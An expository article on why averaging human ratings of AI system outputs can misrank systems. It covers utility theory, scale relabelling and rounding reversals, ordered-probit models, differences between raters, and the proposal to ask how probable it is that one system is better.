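# Combining people's judgements of AI systems: the trouble with average ratings, and asking how probable it is that one system is better

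## What people are asked about AI systems, and what an average of their answers is meant to show

Human evaluation means judging an AI system by asking people about the texts, images or recordings it produces in response to prompts. Researchers use it when there is no correct answer to check against. A program can check whether a system solved an equation, but whether a short story is engaging or a synthetic voice sounds natural depends on what the people who read or hear it think.

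Each participant sees only a small sample of what a system can produce, and participants differ both in taste and in how they answer questions. Researchers must combine these answers into one verdict on the systems, and most do so by averaging. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argued that such an average can rank two systems in the wrong order. They proposed instead asking each participant for the percent chance that one system is better than another, and averaging those answers. Judging this proposal first requires knowing what the ordinary average is supposed to measure.

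### The usual study and three kinds of question

The researcher selects a set of prompts, such as story openings or news articles to summarise, and runs every system on them. Participants, who may be crowdworkers or specialists, then read the outputs and rate each one on a fixed numerical scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. The researcher averages each system's ratings and ranks the systems by their averages.

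In SummEval, a dataset of judgements on summaries, three experts rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, which makes 4,800 ratings for each criterion (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, *Beyond Correlation*, 2024). Speech researchers call the average of all listeners' scores for a recording the "mean opinion score", often on a scale from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent (*Recent Advances in Speech Language Models*, 2024).

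People are most often asked to rate one output at a time. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's study, participants read short stories by five anonymous writers, some of them AI systems. One of the questions began "How would you rate the first continuation written by writer C", and participants answered with a number from 1 to 5, where 5 was best.

In a paired choice, the participant sees two outputs together and picks the better one. Elangovan and colleagues give a typical wording: "Is the output of model-A or Model-B better?" The researcher then uses the number of wins directly or converts wins into scores with a statistical model.

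Ratings and paired choices are judgements of individual outputs, whereas a stated probability is a participant's judgement of the systems themselves, made after reading several outputs from each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked, for example, "what is the % chance that writer B is better than writer A?" Participants answer 100 if they are certain that B is better, 0 if they are certain that B is no better, and 50 if they have no idea.

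Some questions fall between these types. In *TTSDS2* (2025), a study of synthetic speech, listeners rated single clips from 1 to 5. In another test, they compared two clips on a seven-point scale from −3 (the first was much worse) to +3 (the first was much better). The comparison helps when most clips already score near the top of the 1-to-5 scale. But it is still a rating, and averaging it raises the same doubt about whether the steps are equal.

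### Utility, ordinal and cardinal

In economics, utility is the benefit a person gets from something, expressed as a number. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply this idea to generated text, where utility is how good a participant finds the text, either overall or in one respect such as coherence. On this view, a rating is the participant's estimate of the text's utility.

Whether it makes sense to average utilities depends on whether they are ordinal or cardinal. Suppose a participant prefers story A to story B, and B to story C. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 express that order, and so do 100, 2 and 1. If utility is ordinal, both sets describe the participant equally well, because only the order matters. If it is cardinal, the sizes of the differences matter too, so the two sets describe people with different preferences. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C in the first set, but is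 98 times as large in the second.

The zero point and the unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Similarly, replacing every utility u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, does not change what the utilities mean. Each system's mean changes from m to a·m + b, so the system with the higher mean still has the higher mean.

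Ordinal numbers can be changed far more drastically, and such changes can alter the order of the means. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out that a researcher could number the five labelled steps of a satisfaction question 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 instead of 1 to 5 without losing any information. The answers give no reason to prefer either numbering, but the averages depend on which one is used.

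### A system as a lottery over outputs

A participant can say which of two texts is better, but a system can produce any number of texts, some good and some bad, and it may answer the same prompt differently each time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore treat a system as what economists call a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

The prompt is chosen at random, and so is the output the system produces for it, but the two steps can be treated as a single random draw. Suppose that half the prompts call for comedy and half for tragedy, and that a system writes a good story 80% of the time for comedy and 40% of the time for tragedy. Over all the prompts, it writes a good story 60% of the time. If nine in ten prompts called for comedy, it would do so 76% of the time. A study therefore compares systems on a particular mix of prompts, and a ranking from one mix may not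 hold for another.

Comparing two systems now amounts to asking which of two lotteries a person prefers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s for people whose preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. The other two axioms concern mixtures, such as a combined system that passes 70% of prompts to X and the rest to Z. Continuity requires that if Y lies between X and Z in a person's preferences, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to that person as Y. Independence requires that mixing the same share of Z into both X and Y does not change which of the two the person prefers.

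From these axioms one can construct cardinal utilities, and the construction makes clear what the numbers mean. Give the best possible output a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any output in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the participant is indifferent between having that output for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best output with probability p and the worst one otherwise. Call p the utility of the output. Next, swap every output that system X might produce for its equivalent gamble. By independence the participant does not mind the swaps. What remains is one large gamble between the best output and the worst, and the chance of the best is the average of all the p's, each weighted by how often X produces that output. That average is the expected utility of X. Someone who prefers the best output to the worst will take whichever gamble has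 the better chance of the best, so

X is at least as good as Y for the participant exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)],

where E stands for the expected value. A system whose stories have a utility of 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half has an expected utility of 0.6. A participant who meets the axioms prefers it to a system whose stories always have a utility of 0.55.

A researcher who averages ratings is tacitly estimating expected utility, treating the ratings as utilities and the study's outputs as a sample from the lottery. Either assumption can be wrong. The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist for a participant who meets the axioms, but not that the participant enters those numbers on a 1-to-5 form. It also applies to only one person at a time, so it provides no common unit for adding different participants' utilities.

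People may also break the axioms, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt independence in particular. Suppose a participant prefers system X to system Y, and neither ever produces offensive text. A third system, which sometimes does, is then mixed into both in the same share. If the offensive outputs make both mixtures unusable, the participant has no reason to prefer either, although the mixture with X still has the higher expected utility. Other participants might compare systems by their worst outputs alone. The objection is strongest for systems such as public chatbots, where a single bad answer can do serious harm. It is weaker for machine translation judged by professional translators, where Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves consider independence a safe assumption. Even if participants break the axioms, the average rating still gives the mean perceived quality of the outputs, provided the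 ratings measure perceived quality in equal units. But the researcher cannot conclude from it which system the participant would choose.

### Deciding what the summary should mean

Even if a researcher could measure everybody's utility perfectly, they would have to decide how to combine the measurements. Suppose 100 participants compare systems X and Y. Sixty are better off with X, by 1 unit of utility each, and the other forty are better off with Y, by 4 units each.

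| Participants | Better system for them | Gain per person | Gain for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | X | 1 unit | 60 units |
| 40 | Y | 4 units | 160 units |

A majority prefers X, 60 to 40. Y has the higher average utility, which is how good the outputs are for the participants, averaged over participants and outputs. The total gains from Y exceed those from X by 100 units, or 1 unit per person. The averages would be equal if each of the forty people who prefer Y gained 1.5 units from it, and any larger gain puts Y ahead without changing the 60 to 40 split.

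Both summaries are correct, but they answer different questions. A company that offers both systems may want to know how many customers will choose X, and the relevant figure is 60%. A hospital that must install one system for all its staff has reason to care how much each group gains or loses, and by that measure Y is the better choice. If an evaluation reports only that "people preferred X", readers have to guess which question the researcher meant to answer.

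The decision has to be made before the data are collected, since it determines what to ask. If each of the 100 participants only named the better system, the answers would show the 60% but not the 4 units. Stated probabilities would not show the 4 units either, because a participant who is certain that Y is better gives X a 0% chance whether the gain is 1 unit or 4. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their question measures how probable a preference is, but not how strong it is. Only ratings could give an average utility, and only if a unit means the same thing to all 100 participants, as the example assumed.

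"Better" can also refer to different qualities. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged answers to health care questions from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Twenty-four of the studies used five-point scales, and most panels had five members or fewer. Researchers defined "usefulness" differently, so the reviewers had to classify the answers under relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the definition. Twelve studies covered the potential for harm, which a mean can summarise poorly on any scale. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous and the rest are harmless, the average is reassuring, even though a clinic would want to know about the dangerous answer.

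### How common averaging is

Human evaluation has become somewhat less common as automatic judging has spread. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on language generation (systems that write text) from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Researchers still use human judgements to check the automatic ones. Of 433 papers that used both, 254 compared them, and papers with an AI judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include a human evaluation.

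*The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) is the standard count of how researchers analyse ratings. It covers 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences, 37 of which described their scales as Likert scales. Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of related statements whose answers are added up or averaged for each respondent, but all except one of the 37 papers analysed each statement separately.

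In 31 of the 37 papers, the researchers used statistics that treat the steps of the scale as equal, and they gave a reason in only one of those 31. (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite the count as 31 of 38, but the tables in the review list 37 papers.) In 48 further papers with other rating scales, researchers treated the steps as equal in 37 and justified it in two. Amidei and colleagues do not conclude that all these results are mistaken. Statisticians disagree about how much harm the assumption does, and it may have done none in many of the studies, but readers cannot tell which ones without a stated reason.

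The closest recent count comes from a neighbouring field. Syiem and Velloso drew a random sample of papers from CHI 2024, the leading conference on how people use computers, and kept the 94 that reported statistical tests on ordinal answers. These papers report user studies of every kind, only some of which involve AI systems. Of the 527 tests they could classify, 319 (about 61%) assumed equal steps between answers, and nearly half of those were tests that researchers often regard as safe for ordinal data. Syiem and Velloso could not tell whether the researchers had made the assumption knowingly.

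Some researchers now report mean ratings and then check them with a second analysis. For *RbtAct* (2026), people used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate feedback that AI systems wrote on scientific papers. The main results are mean ratings, and an appendix adds an analysis meant to avoid assuming that the steps on the scale are equal. Its results agree with the main ones. One part of this analysis, a score for how high a system's ratings rank among all the ratings, does avoid the assumption. But the appendix also relies on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts one rating from another and then ranks the differences. The test ranks a difference of two steps above a difference of one, wherever they fall on the scale, so Syiem and Velloso count it among the tests that assume equal steps.

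## Checking whether the steps of a rating scale can be averaged

An average of ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but participants may not see the steps as equal. When rating stories, for example, they might use 1 and 2 for two degrees of bad writing and save 3 for anything they would willingly finish, so that the step from 2 to 3 is by far the largest. Unequal steps sometimes change which system has the higher average, and a researcher can often tell from the ratings alone whether they do. We assume for now that all participants space the steps in the same way. Differences between participants add a further problem.

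### When new labels change the winner

Suppose participants give every output of system X a 3, and give half of system Y's outputs a 2 and the other half a 5. Y has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. If we replace the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 1.2, 3, 3.5 and 4, the answers keep their order, but X now has the higher average, 3 to 2.6.

We can see the cause by building up each average one step at a time. A rating of 3 is two steps above the lowest label, one from 1 to 2 and another from 2 to 3. A system's average is therefore the value of the lowest label plus, for each step, the step's size times the share of outputs rated at or above the top of that step.

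| Step | X's outputs above it | Y's outputs above it | Y's lead | Old size | New size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 50% | −0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 50% | +0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 0% | 50% | +0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The difference between the averages is the sum of Y's lead at each step times the size of that step. With the old labels, this is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, so Y is ahead. With the new ones, it is −0.9 + 0.25 + 0.25 = −0.4, so X is ahead. Y has the higher average if going from 3 to 5 is a bigger improvement than going from 2 to 3, and X does if it is a smaller one.

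Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, proved the general rule for happiness surveys. If one system leads or ties at every step, every term in the sum favours it or is zero, so no relabelling that keeps the order can put the other system ahead. If each system leads at some step, some such relabelling reverses the averages, because a researcher can always make the steps that favour the system with the lower average large enough to put it ahead. In statistical terms, a reversal is possible exactly when the two cumulative distributions cross.

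Anyone with the raw ratings can run this check in a spreadsheet. The first step is to calculate the share of each system's ratings that are at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and exactly 5. The second is to subtract one system's shares from the other's. If some differences are positive and others negative, the order of the averages depends on how the steps are spaced, and the differences show which steps matter. Otherwise, the spacing doesn't affect the order.

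A lead of one percentage point at the top of the scale may come from a single output, so a crossing may be due to sampling error. To check, the researcher can redraw the prompts at random many times, with replacement, and count how often the crossing remains. Even if the crossing is real, the data may not support the opposite conclusion well. Kaiser and Vendrik give an example from American surveys between 1973 and 2006, which offered three answers. As national income rose, fewer people called themselves "very happy" and fewer called themselves "not too happy". Average happiness fell slightly if the steps between answers were equal, but rose if the lower step was more than 2.11 times as large as the upper one. No choice of step sizes made the rise statistically significant, so the data did not establish a trend in either direction.

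### How unequal the steps would have to be

The labels 1, 1.2, 3, 3.5 and 4 make one step nine times as large as another. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) proposed a measure of how far such a relabelling departs from equal steps. They divide the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value. The result, which they call the cost, is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. For the labels above, it is 0.48.

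A much smaller departure is enough to change the winner in this example. Let d be one system's lead at each step, as in the fourth column of the table, m the average of these leads, s their standard deviation (dividing by the number of steps) and K the number of points on the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur's result then gives the smallest cost at which the two averages are equal:

C = |m| / (s·√(K − 2)).

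Here m is 0.125, s is 0.415 and K is 5, so C is 0.17. If an equal step has size 1, each step in this least unequal relabelling has size 1 − m(d − m)/s². (If any size is negative, the formula does not apply and the researcher needs a numerical search.) For X and Y, the labels are 1, 2.09, 3.55, 4.27 and 5. Lengthening the step from 2 to 3 any further, and shortening the steps above it to compensate, puts X ahead.

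To judge whether a departure of 0.17 from equal steps is large, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants then moved markers along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them. Among the 883 who passed the checks for attention and understanding, the average departure was 0.17 after corrections for careless placement. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a departure above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24.

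So reversing the order of X and Y takes about as much inequality between steps as a typical participant shows, but it also depends on which steps are larger. In an experiment that Kaiser and Vendrik describe, the economist Van Praag asked 361 people to place five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good", on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their average positions were 0.09, 0.20, 0.47, 0.67 and 0.87. The steps between these positions also have a cost of 0.17. But when the positions replace the labels 1 to 5, Y still leads X, by 0.53 to 0.47, because the step from "bad" to the middle phrase, though the largest, is smaller than the two steps above it combined.

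Economists have used such measurements to defend averaging. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates of how wellbeing varies with things such as income or marriage, taken from 73 economics papers. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling of the scale, but only about 25% could if the unevenness of the relabelled steps had to stay within the range of 0.15 to 0.20 that they consider typical. Of the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions, almost none that were significant at the 5% level could change sign within that range.

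Kaiser and Vendrik had reached a similar conclusion with 557,999 answers from a German survey that used a scale from 0 to 10. No relabelling could reverse the finding that unemployed people were less satisfied. When they left out respondents' other characteristics, relabelling could reverse the link between income and satisfaction, but only with absurd labels. If each step were a constant multiple of the step below it, the multiple would have to be at least 24.

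The defence supports claims about the direction of a difference better than claims about its size or statistical significance. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's data, about 85% of the main estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance under typical departures from equal steps. The average ratio of the estimated harm of unemployment to the benefit of income ranged from 2 to 5. A claim that one system beats another with p = 0.03, or that a new method gains twice as much as an old one, is therefore less secure than a claim that one system has a large, clear lead.

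It is also uncertain how far these measurements apply to ratings of AI systems. People rating their own lives from 0 to 10 may use the numbers more evenly than people rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Kaiser and Vendrik suspect that steps become less equal when a scale has very few. When they matched a three-point American happiness question to a ten-point question on life satisfaction, the upper step was 0.62 times the size of the lower one.

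### Rounding hides differences within a step

Relabelling gives every 3 the same new value. With only five numbers to choose from, a participant has to give the same rating to outputs of different quality, so the outputs rated 3 from one system may be better than those rated 3 from another.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that this can reverse a ranking even if participants see all the steps as equal. They assume that a participant's utility for an output lies between 0 and 5 and that the participant rounds it up, so that 2.1 and 2.9 both become 3. The rounding error is the rating minus the utility. Averaging over a system's outputs gives

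mean rating = mean utility + mean rounding error.

Suppose system X's outputs always have a utility of 2.9, so the participant rates them all 3. Half of Y's outputs have a utility of 2.1 and half have 3.1, so the participant rates them 3 and 4. X is better, with a mean utility of 2.9 against Y's 2.6, but its mean rating is lower, at 3 against 3.5, because rounding up adds 0.1 to each of X's utilities and 0.9 to each of Y's.

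A reversal happens whenever the true lead is smaller than the difference between the mean rounding errors. That difference cannot exceed one step, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that only systems of similar average quality are at risk, but they add that new systems are often only slightly better than old ones. Reversals can happen even when utilities are rounded to the nearest whole number. If X's outputs always have a utility of 2.4 and Y's have 1.6 or 2.6 equally often, X is better by 0.3 on average, but its mean rating is 2 and Y's is 2.5.

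The comparison of shares cannot detect this kind of reversal. In the first example, all the ratings of both systems are at least 3, and half of Y's ratings but none of X's are 4. Y leads or ties at every step, so relabelling the steps cannot put X ahead, even though X is better.

The examples depend on outputs whose utilities bunch together just above or just below a rounding point. If each system's utilities spread evenly over a few whole steps, the mean rounding error is half a step for both and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one mean from the other. The danger is greatest when a system's outputs are very consistent, the scale is coarse and the true difference is small. Kaiser and Lepinteur found little sign of this problem in their own field, where asking about life satisfaction on a continuous scale and on a scale with separate steps gave almost the same estimates.

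### Estimating the thresholds with an ordered-probit model

A researcher can estimate where the steps lie instead of assuming that they are equal. In the ordered-probit model, a participant who judges an output has a hidden impression of its quality, which can take any value on a continuous scale. For a given system, these hidden values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across outputs and participants, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Four thresholds, t₁ to t₄, divide the hidden scale into five ranges. The participant answers 1 if the hidden value is below t₁, 2 if it is between t₁ and t₂, and so on up to 5 if it is above t₄.

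The chance of each rating is then the area under the bell curve between two neighbouring thresholds:

P(rating = k) = Φ((tₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((tₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. (For the lowest rating the second term is 0, and for the highest the first term is 1.)

Syiem and Velloso illustrate the calculation with a group whose hidden values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the ratings are 1, the first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of a standard bell curve lies below that point. If another 15% of the ratings are 2, the second threshold is at −0.67, with 25% of the curve below it. If a second system's hidden values average 0.5 higher with the same spread, the thresholds stay where they are, and the model predicts that about 4% of its ratings will be 1 and 8% will be 2.

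In a real analysis, software works backwards from the ratings to find the thresholds and the difference between systems that make those ratings most probable. The researcher then reports, for example, that the second system is better by 0.5 standard deviations of hidden quality. Because the model estimates the thresholds from the data, changing the numbers printed on the form doesn't affect the result as long as their order stays the same.

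In this model, averages can also mislead when the thresholds are equally spaced. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) demonstrates three errors that can follow from treating ratings as equally spaced numbers: finding a difference that does not exist, missing one that does, and getting its direction wrong. A graph in the paper shows that these errors arise because the mean rating depends on both the mean and the spread of the hidden values.

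In this example, the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. System A is consistent, with a hidden mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives it a mean rating of 4.00. System B is erratic, with a standard deviation of 2.

| B's hidden mean | B's true lead over A | B's mean rating | What the mean ratings suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0 | 3.67 | A is better, although the two are equal |
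| 4.3 | 0.3 | 3.85 | A is better, although B is |
| 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.02 | Almost no difference, although B is better |

The scale puts B at a disadvantage because it stops at 5. B's best outputs are far above the threshold for a 5 but can't be rated any higher, while its poor outputs can be rated as low as 1. Comparing the shares does provide a warning here, because in the middle row A has the larger share of ratings at or above 2, 3 and 4, but 46% of B's ratings are 5, against 16% of A's.

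According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging the answers to several questions does not solve the problem, and an analysis that treats the ratings as equally spaced cannot reliably detect it. They surveyed articles that mentioned Likert scales in three leading psychology journals, and every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as equally spaced.

### What the model gains and what it assumes

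The most direct evidence on text-generating systems comes from Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* They studied statistical power, which is how often a study would detect a real difference between two systems. They first fitted ordered-probit models to existing ratings of generated text to learn how much participants and outputs typically vary. They then used these models to simulate studies in which they knew the true difference.

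Each simulated study compared two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 outputs per system and 3 or 10 ratings per output. No participant rated more than 25 outputs. The true difference between the systems was a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the average distance between neighbouring thresholds. Howcroft and Rieser ran 100 simulations for each combination, at several levels of variation. They analysed the same ratings with an ordered-probit model and with a linear model that assumes equal steps. Both allowed for differences between participants and between outputs.

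The ordered-probit model detected the difference more often than the linear model in every setting. Its advantage was largest when the true difference was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 outputs, it did about as well as the linear model with 100. In the real ratings, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. A researcher with 100 outputs and 3 ratings each would need the ordered-probit model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, unless variation was low.

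These results probably overstate the benefit. Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from ordered-probit models, so the favoured method was correct by construction, but real participants may not behave as it assumes. They also never simulated a true difference of zero, so the results do not show how often each method would find a difference between two equally good systems. A method that makes this error more often will also seem more powerful. Still, the linear model did no better than the ordered-probit model even when differences were large and variation was low, conditions in which it should have done well.

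Syiem and Velloso recommend the same kind of model, but it remains uncommon in their field. They examined 94 conference papers, in which researchers fitted a statistical model to ordinal answers 28 times. Ten of those models were designed for ordinal data. To show what such a model can add, they reanalysed an experiment on learning in virtual reality. The original researchers had compared means in the standard way and found no differences in any of nine kinds of workload. When Syiem and Velloso fitted an ordered-probit model to the same answers, they found that two of the groups differed in physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence of real differences, because they compared three groups with a fourth on nine questions. With 27 comparisons, you would expect one or two p-values below 0.05 by chance alone.

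The model doesn't assume equal steps, but it makes other assumptions. Its standard form assumes that the hidden values have the same spread for every system, which is false in the example of the consistent and the erratic system. Researchers can let the spread differ, but they have to request this in the software. The standard form also assumes that a better system shifts the hidden values by the same amount at every threshold, but a system might produce fewer terrible outputs without producing more excellent ones. Syiem and Velloso mention the Brant test, which checks this assumption, and extended models that relax it.

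The shape of the hidden distribution is harder to check. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that rankings of average happiness depend on this shape and that survey answers cannot reveal it. In a small example from a 2014 version of the paper, two groups answer a three-point question as follows.

| | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 25% | 55% |
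| Group B | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Group A leads or ties at both steps, so it has the higher average under every labelling. Yet when Bond and Lang fitted a separate bell curve to each group, with the thresholds at 0 and 1, A's hidden mean was lower, at −0.18 compared with −0.14 for B. More of A's members are in the top category, which requires a wider curve. Because a bell curve is symmetric, the extra width also lengthens the lower tail, which makes A's unhappy members appear unhappier than B's. No survey answer shows this difference, which comes from fitting the curve to answers at the other end of the scale.

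The argument extends to any two bell curves with different spreads. The wider curve has more of its area in both tails, so the cumulative distributions must cross somewhere, even if the shares at the few observed thresholds do not. Stretching the hidden scale at one end then reverses the order of the means without changing any rating. Two estimated spreads are practically never identical, so such a transformation almost always exists. In the 2019 version, Bond and Lang reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research with transformations that they consider plausible. In 2014 they had also ranked countries by average happiness, first with the upper end of the scale stretched and then with the lower end. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.16, and Ghana went from happiest to third least happy.

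Kaiser and Vendrik reply that such reversals depend on people at the extremes whose reactions nobody has observed. They regard a reversal as "highly speculative" when all the observed shares point the same way. They also question whether happiness can rise or fall without limit, as a bell curve requires. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary happiness research, since the existence of a reversing transformation is not evidence that people feel that way.

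For AI systems, the differences hidden at the ends of a rating scale are sometimes less speculative. A medical answer that is merely useless and one that could kill a patient may both receive a 1, and no one can tell them apart from the ratings alone.

### What a slider from 0 to 100 changes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend replacing five-point scales with continuous ones, such as a slider from 0 to 100. This nearly eliminates the rounding problem. If the slider records whole numbers, rounding can shift the difference between two systems by at most 1 point in 100, compared with a whole step on a five-point scale. Some additional rounding remains when participants stick to round numbers such as 50 and 75.

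They also recommend continuous scales as a remedy for unequal steps, but equal distances on a slider may not stand for equal differences in utility. Suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1 and that participants, who are reluctant to give high scores, set the slider at 100 times the square of the utility. System X always has a utility of 0.6, so it scores 36. System Y has a utility of 0.2 half the time and 0.9 the other half, so it scores 4 and 81. X has the higher average utility (0.6 against 0.55), but Y has the higher average score (42.5 against 36).

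As before, a researcher can compare the shares of scores above each point on the slider. In this example, half of Y's scores and none of X's are above 50, but all of X's scores and only half of Y's are above 20. The distributions cross, so which system has the higher average depends on how participants translate utility into slider positions.

There is little direct evidence on how people space the steps of a rating scale. Kaiser and Vendrik cite a Dutch survey in which people reported their happiness both on a slider and on a scale from 0 to 9. When a researcher matched the two sets of answers, neighbouring steps mostly had fairly similar widths on the slider, except at the rarely used bottom of the scale. But this comparison treats the slider as correct, so it cannot show that the slider itself is linear. Telling participants that equal distances should stand for equal differences in quality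 may also help, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that participants may not interpret the distances as intended.

A researcher who only needs to rank systems can compare medians instead of means. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that stretching or compressing the scale does not affect a ranking by medians, because the middle output remains in the middle. The medians of two systems often tie on a five-point scale, but much less often on a slider. However, a median does not depend on how bad the outputs in the lower half are. A system that scores 80 on 51% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a higher median than one that always scores 79.

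## Allowing for people who use the same scale differently

Two participants can read the same instructions, treat the steps of a scale as evenly spaced and still mean different things by 70 out of 100. Some people rate more harshly than others, some use more of the scale, and their standards can shift over time. Averaging their ratings doesn't account for these differences.

### Stronger feelings or a wider range

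Suppose that three participants, Ann, Ben and Cara, rate systems X and Y from 0 to 100.

| Participant | X | Y | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 80 | Y |
| Ben | 68 | 62 | X |
| Cara | 68 | 62 | X |
| Average | 52 | 68 | |

Y's average rating is 16 points higher than X's, although two of the three participants prefer X. It can be right to rank Y higher because the minority gains more from it, but only if a point means the same to all three participants.

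Ben and Cara may instead rarely give ratings below 60 or above 70. Suppose each of their ratings is 60 plus a tenth of their utility. Their ratings of 68 and 62 then correspond to utilities of 80 and 20. If Ann's ratings equal her utilities, the average utility is 60 for X and 40 for Y, so X is the better system.

The ratings fit both explanations equally well. Observing Ben's choices would not help, because they do not show how much one of his points is worth compared with one of Ann's. Ann's gap is 60 points, and Ben's and Cara's gaps add up to 12, so X has the higher average utility if one of their points is worth more than five of Ann's.

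Comparing the shares of ratings above each point detects the effect of unequal steps. It does not account for people using the scale differently, because it changes the labels in the same way for everyone, and each participant may need different labels.

### When different people rate different systems

Harshness or leniency alone doesn't bias the comparison if every participant rates both systems. Someone who adds 20 points to every rating raises both averages equally. It can bias the comparison when different people rate different systems.

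Suppose a strict participant would give X 60 and Y 50, and a lenient one would give X 80 and Y 70. Both prefer X by 10 points, and if both rate both systems, X averages 70 and Y averages 60. But if the strict participant rates only X and the lenient one rates only Y, X gets 60 and Y gets 70.

Assigning people to systems at random stops this error from favouring either system in the long run, but it can still be large in a single study. If harshness varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and ten people rate each system, harshness alone gives the difference between the averages a standard error of about 4.5 points. More ratings from the same twenty people would not reduce this standard error. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that when AI models acting as judges are biased, collecting more comparisons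 only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

The simplest solution is to have every participant rate outputs from both systems, preferably for the same prompts. Researchers should also mix the two systems' outputs together. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* draws on a 2022 exercise in which several people scored the same translations from 0 to 100. It points out that a person's errors may change as they get used to the task or grow tired. If everyone rates X first and Y second, such a change looks like a difference between the systems.

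### Agreeing on the best and worst outputs

Boutilier (2003) studied software that makes decisions for people without knowing their exact utilities. Such software can consider many possible utility functions and choose the option with the highest expected utility on average. But this choice can depend on how each function is written, even if the preferences it represents stay the same. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply the same analysis to averaging over the participants in a study.

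Boutilier proved that the average makes sense if preferences satisfy the continuity axiom and a condition called extremum equivalence. Extremum equivalence means that all participants agree on which output is best and which is worst, and that they all give the best output the same value and the worst output the same lower value, which cannot be negative.

This is enough because a researcher can rewrite a participant's utilities only by replacing each u with a·u + b. If the worst output is fixed at 0 and the best at 100, b must be 0 to keep the worst in place, and a must then be 1 to keep the best in place. The numbers in between now mean the same thing for everyone, namely the percentage chance of the best output in the equivalent gamble.

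This would settle which system wins in the example. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara agree on the best and worst possible outputs, that all three space their points evenly, and that Ann rates these outputs 100 and 0. If Ben and Cara each rate the best output 70 and the worst 60, stretching their ratings to the full scale gives X 80 and Y 20, so X wins. If they also use 100 and 0, their original ratings stand, and Y wins.

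The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because if every participant rates both systems, the constant b cancels out of the comparison and only the size of each person's unit matters. The condition also doesn't show that people benefit equally. One participant may need accurate translations at work while another is merely curious, and giving both 100 points between the worst and best output is a decision to count them equally.

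Economists have long faced this problem. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that there seemed to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure in order to compare their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show what such a thing would have to be like. In their simplest case, it is a good for which

u(x with t more units of the good) = u(x) + t

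holds for every person and every starting point x. A difference of 5 in anyone's utility is then worth 5 units of the good to them. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that such units measure what people actually feel. Several goods may also qualify, and ranking options by total utility can give different results depending on which one the researcher picks. With money as the unit, for instance, people who can afford to pay more for a better system would count for more.

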